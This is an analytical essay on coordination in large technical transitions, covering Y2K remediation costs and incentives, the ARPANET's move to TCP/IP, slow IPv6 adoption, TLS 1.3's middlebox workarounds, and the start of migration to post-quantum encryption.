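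The lower rate greatly changes which devices are worth checking. Suppose checking a device costs *k*, a fraction *p* of devices are faulty, and an undetected fault does damage *d*. The owner has to pay for the repair either way, so checking is worthwhile only if *pd* is greater than *k*. If a check costs $100 and 2% of devices are faulty, the owner should check any device whose failure would cost more than $5,000. If 0.001% are faulty, the threshold is $10 million, and it would still make sense to check a nuclear reactor but not an office lift. Organisations got this lower figure only in the last three months of a project that had taken years.

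### What got organisations to act

Computer staff usually knew about the fault before their bosses did. In a May 1995 survey of 535 British organisations, 70% of IT managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had carried out a full audit.

Auditors did a lot to get senior managers' attention. By 1997 most audit firms had written to their clients about Y2K, explaining that a company's critical systems had to be certified before auditors could approve its accounts on the assumption that it would stay in business. Companies then demanded assurances from their suppliers. Some suppliers exploited this by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers had to buy new models.

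Visa used financial penalties to get its member banks to act. About 10% of the machines that read its cards couldn't handle one that expired after 1999. Visa first asked the banks to stop issuing such cards, and then announced monthly penalties for those that still had the problem after April 1997. A report in *The Times* gave the range as £600 to £100,000, depending on volume, although Thomas's text mentions a maximum of £10,000. A penalty made sense because a faulty machine also hurt other banks, whose customers' cards wouldn't work in it. Visa could impose one because it was a consortium of 20,000 banks that all wanted to keep using its network.

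Disclosure rules seem to have worked less well. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, reminded public companies that fraud laws applied to their Y2K disclosures. But the Senate committee's earlier report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests, and found in February 1999 that disclosure was still poor in most industries.

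Companies also had legal reasons to keep quiet. John Koskinen, who ran the American government's Y2K effort, describes them in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*. Almost as soon as he started, people from finance and telecommunications told him their biggest challenge was their own lawyers. The lawyers warned that companies might break antitrust law by exchanging information with competitors, and might be sued if the information turned out to be wrong.

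Similar worries kept information from British hospitals. The Medical Devices Agency, the government body responsible for the safety of medical equipment, thought it would be irresponsible to set up a clearing house for information about Y2K, because it couldn't verify claims about so many different machines. Anderson called this a "shocking evasion of responsibility". Every hospital had to find out for itself, even if another had already tested the same machine.

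The United States dealt with the legal obstacle in October 1998 by passing the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998). If a company labelled a written statement as a Y2K readiness disclosure, people suing the company generally couldn't use the statement to prove that what it said was true. Someone who sued over a false or misleading statement had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it was material, and that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive or been reckless about its accuracy. The Act also made it fairly safe for a company to pass on someone else's statement if it said it hadn't checked it, which addressed roughly the difficulty that had stopped the Medical Devices Agency.

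Until July 2001, the act also exempted companies from antitrust law when they worked together or shared information solely to prevent or correct Y2K failures. They still couldn't agree to fix prices or output, divide up a market or boycott anyone. The act's protections also didn't cover securities filings or stop regulators from bringing cases, and a company could still be sued if its product failed. This seems a sensible way to draft such a law, because companies could discuss faults more safely but still had a reason to fix them.

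It is harder to say how much the act helped. Koskinen writes that it let information flow more freely. But four months after the act became law, the Senate committee reported that fear of litigation was still one of the two most common reasons companies gave for disclosing so little. The other was fear of losing a competitive advantage, which the act did not address.

Koskinen chaired the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which President Clinton created in February 1998. The council identified 25 areas, from electricity to pharmaceuticals, where failures would cause serious trouble for the country. In each area, it asked trade associations to organise the work with a federal agency. It also embarrassed states into acting. When it invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting, those without one quickly appointed one.

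Progress inside the federal government was fast. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) reports that 21% of the main agencies' critical systems were ready in May 1997 and 99.9% in December 1999. The council doesn't deserve all the credit, since a House subcommittee was also publishing report cards on each agency.

Koskinen hoped that about 30 countries would attend a Y2K meeting at the United Nations in December 1998. More than 100 came, though he told Congress that probably half of the delegates "weren't sure why they were there". The International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in February 1999 with money from the World Bank, and more than 170 countries came to a second meeting that June. The Center sent bulletins to its contacts about every ten days and helped run 45 regional conferences. It could not force anyone to act. In its final report, the Center said it had not solved the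 Y2K problem but had helped the people who were solving it.

Such gentle methods could work because most organisations had good reason to repair their own systems. Suppose a repair costs a company 2, and the fault would cost the company 5 and its partners another 5 if left in place. The company gains from the repair whatever its partners do, so it only needs to know about the fault and how to fix it. If the fault would instead cost the company 1 and its partners 9, the repair is just as valuable overall, but the company won't make it without some pressure. A bank's own accounts were probably closer to the first case, and Visa's faulty machines to the second.

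### What it cost

Nobody knows how much the world spent on Y2K. The Senate committee's final report collects several estimates, which disagree even about the United States.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | American government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner Group | United States | $150–225 billion |
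| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private organisations worldwide | $200 billion |
| International Data Corporation | Whole world | $320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | Whole world | $500 billion |

Thomas puts the world total at $300–500 billion but says this figure is "not well evidenced". One difficulty is deciding what to include. A company that replaced its accounting system in 1998 might have replaced it in 2001 anyway, in which case Y2K only brought the purchase forward. Many companies also got something useful for their money, such as their first complete list of the systems they owned.

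### Whether waiting for failures would have been better

John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger before 2000, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", repairing systems only after they broke. He makes an exception for a few critical systems that have to run continuously.

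His main evidence is that people who prepared little had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the man who ran it estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy around the new year. Nothing much happened there, or in the many small businesses and schools that had made no preparations. The Senate committee's February 1999 report cited a survey which found that more than 40% of America's small businesses didn't plan to do anything.

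Quiggin also has a good explanation for why people would overspend. A manager who recommended waiting would get little thanks for the money saved and would be blamed if anything failed, whereas one who recommended checking everything ran almost no risk, because if nothing failed, he or she could credit the checking. The threat of lawsuits increased the incentive to overspend.

He thinks the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. Consultants at Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would happen during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, he concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is a bit too strong. If failures happen independently and one was expected in 1999, there was still a 37% chance (*e*^−1) of seeing none, and about two would be expected in 2000. Even if three were expected in 1999, the chance of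 seeing none would be about one in twenty. The lack of failures in 1999 was therefore strong evidence against hundreds of critical failures, but not strong evidence against a handful.

Anderson's work at Cambridge supports Quiggin, and has the advantage of being published three weeks before the rollover. In 1996 he bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly because Y2K might cause chaos. In 1998 he told the university that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption. The university then surveyed more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, some of which treated patients or ran particle accelerators. None of the faults it found would have seriously affected operations, even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. Anderson concluded that small business owners who were doing nothing seemed to be acting quite rationally.

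Thomas and the International Y2K Cooperation Center reply that the late starters benefited from other people's work. In 1996 a repair cost about $1 to $2 per line of code, but the price later fell to a few cents because automated tools became very good at finding and correcting dates. People had expected it to rise above $4 as programmers became scarce. Repairing a 300,000-line program would have cost about $450,000 at $1.50 a line, but only $9,000 at three cents. Early starters had also found out which kinds of equipment were safe, so late starters didn't have to test those kinds themselves.

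Suppliers helped too. Anderson found that some systems at Cambridge, including all the major capital equipment that Y2K affected, would have failed without new software, which the manufacturers delivered in time. A hospital could wait until its scanner failed and then install a fix only because the manufacturer had already made one. We therefore can't infer from the users who did nothing what would have happened if everyone had done nothing.

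Quiggin has two answers to this. The first is that borrowing from others doesn't fit the official story, in which each organisation had to check vast numbers of individual devices. The second is to ask why Australia shouldn't have copied Italy if borrowing worked so well. This second answer is strong, because Australia officially spent about 12 billion Australian dollars (Quiggin suspects the true figure was lower), and American companies would surely have developed their tools without that spending. But it works only for a country that can count on others to go first. The repair tools were a best-shot good, and if every country had waited for another to provide them, the price per line of code might have stayed high.

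It is also unclear how little the laggards did. Thomas quotes figures from the Center that put Italian spending in 1999 at $2.5 billion, or about $97 per telephone line, compared with about $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of a country's dependence on computers, but half the American rate is still substantial. The Senate committee adds that many countries did a great deal in the last two months of 1999, and that most fixes abroad set computers' clocks back. That was cheap and worked for equipment that didn't need the correct year, though someone would eventually have to replace the fix.

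The Center's use of these figures isn't entirely convincing either. It says national spending was roughly proportional to dependence on computers, but its index, which already adjusts for the number of automated systems, ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. The Center attributes the gap to several causes, including the greater complexity of computerised economies and the savings from starting late. These may well explain some of it, but Bulgaria spent less than a hundredth as much per system as Sweden and had much the same result, which is at least some evidence for Quiggin.

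Y2K failures were probably under-reported. The Senate committee noted that neither companies nor countries had any incentive to admit to problems, and that 32 countries officially reported none even though reliable news services had described many. The committee's list of failures, which it couldn't fully verify, includes malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France. Still, the kind of disaster people had feared, such as a collapsed bank or a week without electricity, would have been hard to hide.

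Fixing on failure also depends on noticing the failure, which is harder when a system produces plausible wrong answers than when it stops working. Such a system can go on doing harm for months. In January 2000, a computer system that nine British hospitals used to assess pregnancies began to miscalculate women's ages. More than 150 women got the wrong results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told that they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies with the condition.

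The harm from waiting may also fall on someone else. Some American shops didn't install a free upgrade to their payment software, and their customers were charged twice. By mid-February 2000, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from medical providers who hadn't upgraded. This did little damage, since the contractors sent the claims back.

But repairs could also cause failures, and people who left harmless faults alone avoided that risk. The worst American incident on the night was at the Pentagon, which lost the ability to process data from some intelligence satellites for two and a half hours and received only a little of it for several days afterwards. Thomas attributes this to a botched Y2K repair.

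In a later essay, *Y2K*, Quiggin predicts that people will never resolve the issue. He also writes that the official American report found that fix on failure was the right approach for small businesses. But the passage he quoted in 2005 says only that most problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone, and that it was difficult to determine how many small businesses had problems.

Quiggin seems right about most small users and non-critical equipment, given that large companies and manufacturers had already done their share of the work. Thomas is right that the fault was real and would have caused serious trouble in large financial and administrative systems, where engineers found and corrected thousands of errors. No one knows how much trouble it would have caused, because no comparable country left its banks and benefit systems unrepaired. Quiggin complains that neither Australia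 nor the United States seriously evaluated the costs and benefits while the evidence was fresh.

Even if people spent too much, their decisions may still have been sensible at the time. In a letter of 24 February 1999, the Senate Special Committee admitted that it couldn't predict what would happen on 1 January 2000, because "The data simply does not exist." According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury had already concluded that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence, and that firms had time to make other arrangements because they knew the date in advance. But someone who believed in early 1999 that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail had good reason to check many of them.

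### Which tasks needed cooperation

Y2K involved several tasks, and they differed in how far an organisation could get alone.

| Task | Kind of work | Could one organisation do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dates in its own programs | Diagnosis | Yes |
| Learning whether a common chip is faulty | Diagnosis | Yes, but every other owner might repeat the work |
| Repairing a program that shares no data | Repair | Yes |
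| Choosing a cut-off for shared data | Repair and collective action | No |
| Testing a chain of connected systems | Diagnosis and collective action | No |
| Getting a careless partner to make repairs | Collective action | No |

The technical work was tedious, but engineers had understood the fault for decades and knew how to repair a date once they had found it. The hard technical question was how many of the billions of chips and programs mattered, and organisations slowed the diagnosis by not cooperating. Anderson complained in December 1999 that many had spent a fortune on the problem but refused to share their findings. If they had pooled their test results in 1997, they might have discovered then that hardly any embedded chips would fail, and saved much of the money they spent looking for faulty ones.

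Collective action mattered most where one organisation's fault would hurt others, as with shared data and Visa's machines. Much of the other work needed only information and a manager willing to act on it, since a bank that corrects its own accounts benefits even if no other bank does. The most expensive mistakes may have come from treating every system as though it were a weakest link. Thomas notes that systems turned out to be less tightly connected than people feared, so a small firm that did nothing mostly put itself at risk.

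## Changing the internet's protocols: TCP/IP, IPv6 and TLS 1.3

Many Y2K repairs helped whoever made them, even if nobody else made any. Replacing an internet protocol is usually harder to do alone. A protocol specifies what each message must contain and how the receiver should respond. A computer can't use a new protocol to communicate unless other computers follow it too, so the protocol's value depends on how many others have adopted it.

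Three attempts to change the internet's protocols went very differently. The ARPANET, the internet's ancestor, switched to TCP/IP about fourteen months after its managers published a plan. Engineers specified IPv6 in the 1990s, and the move to it is roughly half finished. TLS 1.3, which encrypts web traffic, broke so many connections in early trials that Google had to withdraw it, but its designers found a workaround in less than a year.

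### The ARPANET's switch in 1983

The ARPANET was a research network that the American Defense Department began installing in 1969. Its computers, or hosts, used a protocol called NCP, which was inadequate for linking the ARPANET to newer radio and satellite networks. Researchers began developing a replacement in 1973. The result was a pair of protocols, TCP and IP, that the internet still uses.

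In *NCP/TCP transition plan*, the computer scientist Jon Postel (1981) told every organisation on the network to start converting its hosts by 1 January 1982 and set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch. Several hosts already ran the new protocols, so people knew that the protocols worked and what mistakes programmers were likely to make. Postel warned programmers not to save effort by skipping the check that data had arrived intact: "DO NOT BE TEMPTED! Others have and they have been caught!"

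During the changeover, some hosts would have only NCP and others only TCP/IP. The plan provided relay hosts that ran both, so a user could log in to a relay and connect from there to a host of the other kind. Postel worried about overloading the relays. He estimated demand roughly by multiplying the number of NCP-only hosts by the number of TCP-only hosts, since each such pair needed a relay to communicate. If the initial 200 hosts had split evenly, the load would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. But he expected most hosts to run both protocols for a while, and those hosts needed no relay. He projected 85 NCP-only hosts, 45 TCP-only hosts and 100 with both in September 1982, which gives a peak load of 3,825. A site that ran both protocols therefore helped the other sites, because both groups could reach it without a relay.

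The Defense Department ran the ARPANET and had made TCP and IP the standard for all its packet networks. NCP and the relays were due to shut down on 1 January 1983, which would cut off any site that hadn't converted. Everyone faced the same deadline, as they later did with Y2K, but people had chosen this one.

The date probably worked partly by changing what people expected. Postel projected 250 hosts by the end of 1982. A site manager who believed the other 249 would drop NCP had good reason to convert, whether or not anyone in Washington would have punished a delay. Without a common date, the same manager might reasonably have waited for the others.

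Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, point out that the switch to TCP/IP involved few enough hosts to make a flag day, when everyone changes at once, manageable. They also say the Defense Department's research agency paid for a version of the new protocols that anyone could copy. Many people think this free code is why IP later beat IPX, a commercial rival that arguably had the better initial design. The authority behind the switch could therefore both set a deadline and make it cheaper to meet.

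### Why IPv6 could not simply replace IPv4

The ARPANET adopted version 4 of IP (IPv4), which has 32-bit addresses. That allows about 4.3 billion addresses, which seemed ample when the network had a few hundred hosts. By the early 1990s engineers could see that it would not be enough, and at the end of 1995 they published IPv6. Its addresses have 128 bits, so the number of possible addresses is 39 digits long and nobody expects to run out again.

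The technical answer to the shortage is therefore more than thirty years old, but IPv4 and IPv6 can't communicate directly. Every IPv4 message has 32 bits for the sender's address and 32 for the recipient's, so IPv6's longer addresses don't fit. APNIC, which distributes internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports in *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) that early efforts to design a protocol that could absorb IPv4 unchanged did not prove viable.

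One way to handle the incompatibility between IPv4 and IPv6 is to run both, which engineers call dual stack. A dual-stack computer uses IPv6 with computers that support it and IPv4 with the rest. The original plan was for everyone to run both until all computers had IPv6, and then to retire IPv4. But a dual-stack computer still needs an IPv4 address, so running both doesn't ease the address shortage until people can turn IPv4 off.

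Translation avoids this. When a computer with only IPv6 looks up a website with only IPv4, a directory server returns a made-up IPv6 address that contains the site's real IPv4 address. The computer sends its message to that address. A gateway on the way extracts the IPv4 address, forwards the message from an IPv4 address of its own, and converts the reply. Google recently added support for this method to a service that manages large groups of computers (Mitchell, 2026, *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine*). Very large AI installations can run out of private IPv4 addresses before they run out of computing power or electricity.

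### How address sharing weakened the reason to move

Network address translation, or NAT, lets many devices share one IPv4 address. A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address that works only inside the home. When a phone requests a web page, the router replaces the private address with its own public one and adds a port number, which it uses to send the reply back to the right device. Internet providers can do the same for whole neighbourhoods. Each address has about 65,000 port numbers, so a provider that reserves 1,000 for each home can share one address among 65 homes.

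NAT was much easier to adopt than IPv6 because whoever installed it benefited immediately and didn't need anybody else to change. But a device behind a NAT is hard to reach from outside, which is a nuisance for video calls and online games. Engineers then invented workarounds, which people who had the problem could install themselves.

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's design, recommended that such fixes be temporary and come with an exit plan. It warned that people would come to depend on more general fixes. *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions* (Thaler, 2017) concludes that the fixes, along with other improvements to IPv4, kept reducing the incentive to adopt IPv6.

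Suppose, for example, that moving to IPv6 costs a company 4, and that the address shortage causes it losses of 10, spread evenly over everyone it communicates with. Moving removes the losses only with partners who have also moved, so if a share *s* of them have, the company gains 10*s* − 4. If NAT halves the losses, the gain is 5*s* − 4. The last row of the table returns to losses of 10 but assumes a better design that gives half the benefit at once, whatever anyone else does. The gain is then 5 + 5*s* − 4.

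| A company's gain from moving | 10% have moved | 40% have moved | 70% have moved | Everyone has moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the benefit depends on others | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| The same, after NAT halves the trouble | −3.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Half the benefit comes at once | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

In the top row, everyone would be 6 better off if all moved, but nobody wants to move until 40% of the others have. This is a many-player stag hunt. NAT raises the threshold to 80% and cuts the gain from 6 to 1, so people have less reason to move or to organise a move. In the bottom row, the cost and total benefit are the same as in the top row, but even the first company gains from moving, so no agreement is necessary.

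The example also suggests why modest subsidies achieved little. A tax break worth 1 lowers the threshold from 40% to 30% in the top row, and from 80% to 60% after NAT, but both are still out of reach when hardly anyone has moved. South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives for IPv6, while Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support it. Thaler judges that few of these measures were worth enough to drive much adoption. Belgium may be an exception. York (2014), in *Google's IPv6 Traffic Hits 5% Globally, 28% in Belgium, 12% in USA and Germany*, found Belgian adoption far ahead of that in the United States and Germany, though this doesn't show that the requirement caused it.

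Real companies aren't identical, which is probably why IPv6 has neither stayed at zero nor suddenly taken over. An established provider with plenty of IPv4 addresses and expensive equipment has good reason to wait. A fast-growing newcomer has to find addresses for all its customers, so it may benefit from building on IPv6 from the start. APNIC gives the example of Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator.

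### Attempts to make everyone move together

Websites had another reason not to be the first to turn on IPv6. Some people's computers tried to use IPv6 even though their IPv6 connection didn't work properly. If only one search engine turned it on, those people would find that site slow or unreachable and might switch to a competitor. Search engines could avoid losing users this way by all turning it on together, since the competitors would then have the same problem.

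The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the internet's development, therefore organised World IPv6 Day in 2011. Competing companies turned on IPv6 together, planning to turn it off at the end of the day. After finding no serious problems, some left it on. At World IPv6 Launch a year later, websites turned it on permanently, and large internet providers committed to enabling it for at least 1% of their users. This was coordination in the ordinary sense, and Thaler considers it a success. It addressed companies' fear of losing customers but did little to persuade providers that saw no business case for IPv6.

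Exaggeration also hurt the case for IPv6. Some early advocates overstated its security benefits and the drawbacks of NAT, or predicted that addresses would run out years before they did. Thaler reports that some people concluded the protocol itself lacked credibility. Adoption didn't rise much until a few years after several regions had run out of addresses.

### How far IPv6 has got

York recorded that IPv6 passed 5% of Google's traffic in December 2014. *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that it first exceeded half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10%. Its share rose by an average of about four percentage points a year. The national figures range from 73% in France and 72% in India to 17% in Italy, 10% in Spain and 4% in Egypt. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* reports, from APNIC's data, that Brazil reached 60% in October.

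APNIC's own worldwide figure for April was only 42%. APNIC tests connections through online advertisements and weights each country by its number of internet users. It suggests treating its figure and Google's as the ends of a likely range. Both figures measure users rather than the whole internet. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, the network engineer Randy Bush (2026) dismisses Google's number as "us humans looking at youtube" and notes that IPv6 is about 10% of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks hand data to each other. That share may understate IPv6 use, because big companies keep copies of popular videos inside internet providers' networks, so an exchange carries such a video once, however many customers watch it.

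China shows how wide the gap between IPv6 users and IPv6 traffic can be. The government has run a national IPv6 programme with targets, and *我国IPv6活跃用户数达8.69亿* (宫, 2026), a Xinhua article, reports that 77% of the country's internet users were active on IPv6 by December 2025. State pressure seems to have helped get people connected, which is more than most governments managed, but IPv6 carried only 34% of the traffic.

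A connection uses IPv6 only if both ends support it. More than half of the website hosts in one survey do, mostly because of a few large hosting and cloud companies, according to CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers*. But a web page usually also loads fonts, advertisements and other material from outside services, and the computer scientist Sachin Kumar Singh found that this chain of services often doesn't work fully over IPv6, so a site's owner can't turn off IPv4 support just because the site itself is ready.

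APNIC rejects the idea that IPv6's slow rise to 50% shows a systemic failure. It points out that companies had invested heavily in IPv4 and wanted a return, and that nobody runs the internet by command. This is a fair defence of the individual companies. It also suggests that much of the delay may not have been a coordination failure. If NAT made IPv4 good enough, some companies would have gained little from moving even if everyone else had moved too. But NAT isn't free, and the companies that still run both protocols are paying for two systems because others haven't moved.

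### Why TLS 1.3 broke connections

The TLS protocol encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Version 1.3, which became a standard in 2018, is more secure than version 1.2 and sets up connections faster. It looked easy to adopt gradually, because a browser and a website agree on a version when they connect. If only one of them has the new version, they use the old one.

But companies and schools often install firewalls and similar equipment, known as middleboxes, between the browser and the website to inspect traffic. Some of these broke the connection when both ends chose TLS 1.3. Their makers had not followed the rules of TLS 1.2 properly, but nobody had noticed because the equipment worked with all earlier traffic. An engineer quoted in Security Boulevard's *You Can Now Help Identify Middleboxes Holding Back TLS 1.3 Adoption* (2017) said that "unused joints rust shut".

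Chromium, the project that develops the software behind Google's Chrome browser, tested a draft of TLS 1.3 from late 2016. It found that the share of failed connections to a server that supported the new version rose from 1.7% to 7.7%. That was far too many failures for a browser whose users could easily install a different one, so Google withdrew the draft.

One solution was for the browser to retry with TLS 1.2 whenever TLS 1.3 failed. Browser makers had done this with earlier versions and regretted it, because an attacker who can interrupt a connection can then force both sides to use weaker protection. Repairing every faulty middlebox would have meant finding thousands of owners who didn't know anything was wrong.

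The Chrome team instead made TLS 1.3 look more like TLS 1.2. A connection now gives the old version number in the usual place and the real one in a separate field. It also includes a message from TLS 1.2 that TLS 1.3 doesn't need but middleboxes look for. In *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, the Mozilla engineer Eric Rescorla (2017) called such changes a bit annoying but basically superficial, because they don't affect the cryptography.

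They worked, as tests in Chrome and in Mozilla's Firefox showed.

| Share of connections or browsers that failed | Comparison rate | TLS 1.3 without the disguise | TLS 1.3 with the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, early test | 1.7% | 7.7% | not tested |
| Chrome, later test | 1.4% | not tested | 1.2% |
| Firefox, test version for the public | 1.58% | 2.95% | 1.63% |
| Firefox, version for early testers | 4.85% | 5.02% | 4.81% |

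The best evidence is in the third row, from Rescorla's *Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (2017). About 161,000 browsers each tried all three versions in random order, and the experiment counted a failure only if five attempts in a row failed. TLS 1.3 clearly failed more often than TLS 1.2 without the disguise, but with it the difference was small enough to be chance. Rescorla (2017) later corrected one of the counts, which raises the middle figure from the 2.91% he first gave. The last row, from Rescorla's *More compatibility measurement results* (2017), shows differences in the same direction, but none is statistically significant.

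Despite the disguise, new problems appeared in December 2017, when Google turned on a nearly final version for 95% of the ordinary Chrome users who had updated. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, reports that the web pages for controlling some Canon printers stopped working. The printers' software used the number 40 for a feature of its own, and TLS 1.3 used the same number for something else. Canon planned an update, but few people update their printers. Benjamin suggested that the designers choose another number, since they had plenty, and they did so in the next draft a few weeks later.

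A Cisco security product was harder to accommodate. In one mode, it intercepted connections and passed on parts of messages that it didn't understand. Owners could apparently avoid the problem by turning that mode off, but only Cisco could fix the mode itself. Google had previously declined to name faulty products, but Benjamin now named them because the designers needed the manufacturers' help. The designers had probably run out of workarounds, and other companies were about to adopt TLS 1.3.

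### How far design can replace agreement

IPv6 supports the view that a known fix can be delayed for a very long time because people have to coordinate to adopt it, while TLS 1.3 supports the view that better design can remove much of the need for coordination. But both cases involved technical work and coordination. IPv6 spread partly because engineers built translators that let a provider move before its neighbours did. The TLS designers needed cooperation from Google, Mozilla and Facebook, which ran their own tests and shared the results before the standards group accepted the changes.

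After the redesign, success depended mainly on a few companies whose engineers already worked together, rather than on thousands of middlebox owners. APNIC's *TLS 1.3* (2022) adds that Facebook and Google controlled both ends of many connections, through their apps or browsers and their own websites, so they could experiment without asking anyone. This counts against the claim that a failure to act together is only a coordination problem, because the middlebox owners never acted together and engineers made it unnecessary for them to do so.

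It is also doubtful that TLS 1.3 was a known fix in early 2017. The cryptography was nearly finished, but nobody knew how many middleboxes would break the protocol. Chromium's developers wrote that they would not have learned of the faults without testing on real users. An outsider who saw the new protocol stall might have blamed a lack of will, when engineers had not yet fully diagnosed the problem.

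Thaler and Aboba, engineers who studied earlier protocols, conclude that early success depends most on meeting a real need and on incremental deployability, which means that early adopters benefit even if the rest of the internet doesn't change. Good technical design matters little at first. Ideally, each organisation that has to make a change gains more than the change costs it, as in the bottom row of the IPv6 example. Thaler adds that people who analyse others' incentives are prone to wishful thinking.

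One of Thaler's cases shows how small a helpful change can be. Explicit congestion notification, a standard from 2001, lets network equipment warn computers that a link is getting crowded instead of discarding data. Early on, it made some home routers crash, so firewalls began blocking it and adoption stalled. In the late 2000s, the makers of Linux and Windows set their servers to use the feature when another computer requested it, but never to request it first, which carried almost no risk for the server's owner. Support among the million most popular websites rose from near zero in 2008 to 65% in late 2014. The remaining step was harder, because users would see a benefit only once network operators also configured their equipment to send the warnings.

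Design can also keep a protocol easy to change. Browser makers now include meaningless values in some TLS messages, a practice called GREASE. A middlebox that can't handle unfamiliar values then fails immediately, and its maker has to fix it. The practice has to start before anyone needs the flexibility, and it came too late for equipment that people had already installed.

Backward compatibility, which lets new systems work with old ones, makes a new protocol easier to adopt but also makes the old one easier to keep. Keeping IPv4 mostly adds expense. Keeping an old encryption method can be dangerous, because an attacker may be able to force two computers back to it for as long as both still accept it. The move to quantum-resistant encryption carries the same risk. Thaler notes that adopting two technologies is not the same as moving from one to the other. Disguising TLS 1.3 got it past the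 middleboxes but gave nobody a reason to turn off TLS 1.2.

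## Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Organisations began replacing their encryption because a quantum computer that nobody has built yet could break it. The problem changed while they were working on it. Late in 2026, with the work well under way, AI systems found weaknesses in some of the old encryption and less serious ones in the mathematics behind the new. Engineers moving to IPv6 had a more stable problem, because they always knew that IPv4 had too few addresses, and that was still true thirty years later.

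### What public-key encryption does

In ordinary encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message, so two people first need a safe way to share the key. Public-key encryption removes this need by giving each person two keys, a public one that they publish and a private one that they keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can read it.

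In RSA, one of the oldest such systems, the recipient picks two prime numbers, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with the power senders should use, which in this example is also 3. To encrypt the number 4, a sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of a private number, 7, and divides by 33, which leaves the original message, 4, as the remainder. The recipient worked out the 7 from the two primes, and anyone who can split 33 into its factors can do the same. Real RSA keys usually have at least 617 digits, and nobody has publicly shown how an ordinary computer could factor such a number in a useful time.

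Elliptic-curve encryption uses a different calculation that is also easy to do and hard to undo. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster, could undo both. Longer keys would hardly help, because doubling a key's length multiplies the quantum computer's work by only about eight. According to GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), today's quantum computers can't break this encryption. Most industry experts expect one eventually will, possibly as soon as the 2030s, but their estimates vary widely.

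Public-key methods do two jobs. The first is key establishment, in which a browser and a website agree on a secret key. They then use that key for ordinary encryption, which quantum computers threaten much less. The second is digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a software update.

### Hiding a secret in a lattice

The main replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The same idea can be written as school algebra with small errors added. Suppose the secret is *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. Publishing 3*x* + 5*y* = 21 and 4*x* + *y* = 11 reveals it, because anyone can solve the equations. If the published totals are 22 and 10 instead, each wrong by one, the solution is about 1.65 and 3.41, which is still close enough to guess the secret. But with 512 or more unknowns, and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, small errors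 make the secret impractical to recover by any published method, with or without a quantum computer.

Writing out that many separate equations would make the keys very large, so cryptographers generate many equations from one by following a fixed pattern. They call the result a structured lattice. A medium-strength public key then takes 1,184 bytes, compared with more than 15,000 for FrodoKEM, a similar system without the pattern. An attacker may be able to exploit the pattern, so the designers accepted some extra risk in return for efficiency.

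The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards for civilian use, began looking for replacements in 2016. It released three standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. ML-KEM is for key establishment and ML-DSA is for signatures, and both use structured lattices. SLH-DSA is a slower signature method that doesn't use lattices.

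### Why waiting already costs something

An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists. The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) gives this as one reason to act before then.

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* the number of years until a quantum computer can break it. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will be exposed while it still needs to be secret.

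Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 10 years, needs 7 years to replace its encryption, and expects a quantum computer that can break the old encryption to arrive in 12 years. The hospital is already late, because 10 plus 7 is more than 12. Anything it encrypts after year 2 must stay secret beyond year 12, but it will keep using the old encryption until year 7, so five years' worth of records will be exposed. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish the replacement in two years. Each year it delays starting exposes another year's worth of records.

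| Data stays secret for | Migration takes | Machine arrives in | Exposed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7 years | 12 years | 5 years' worth |
| 1 year | 7 years | 12 years | none |
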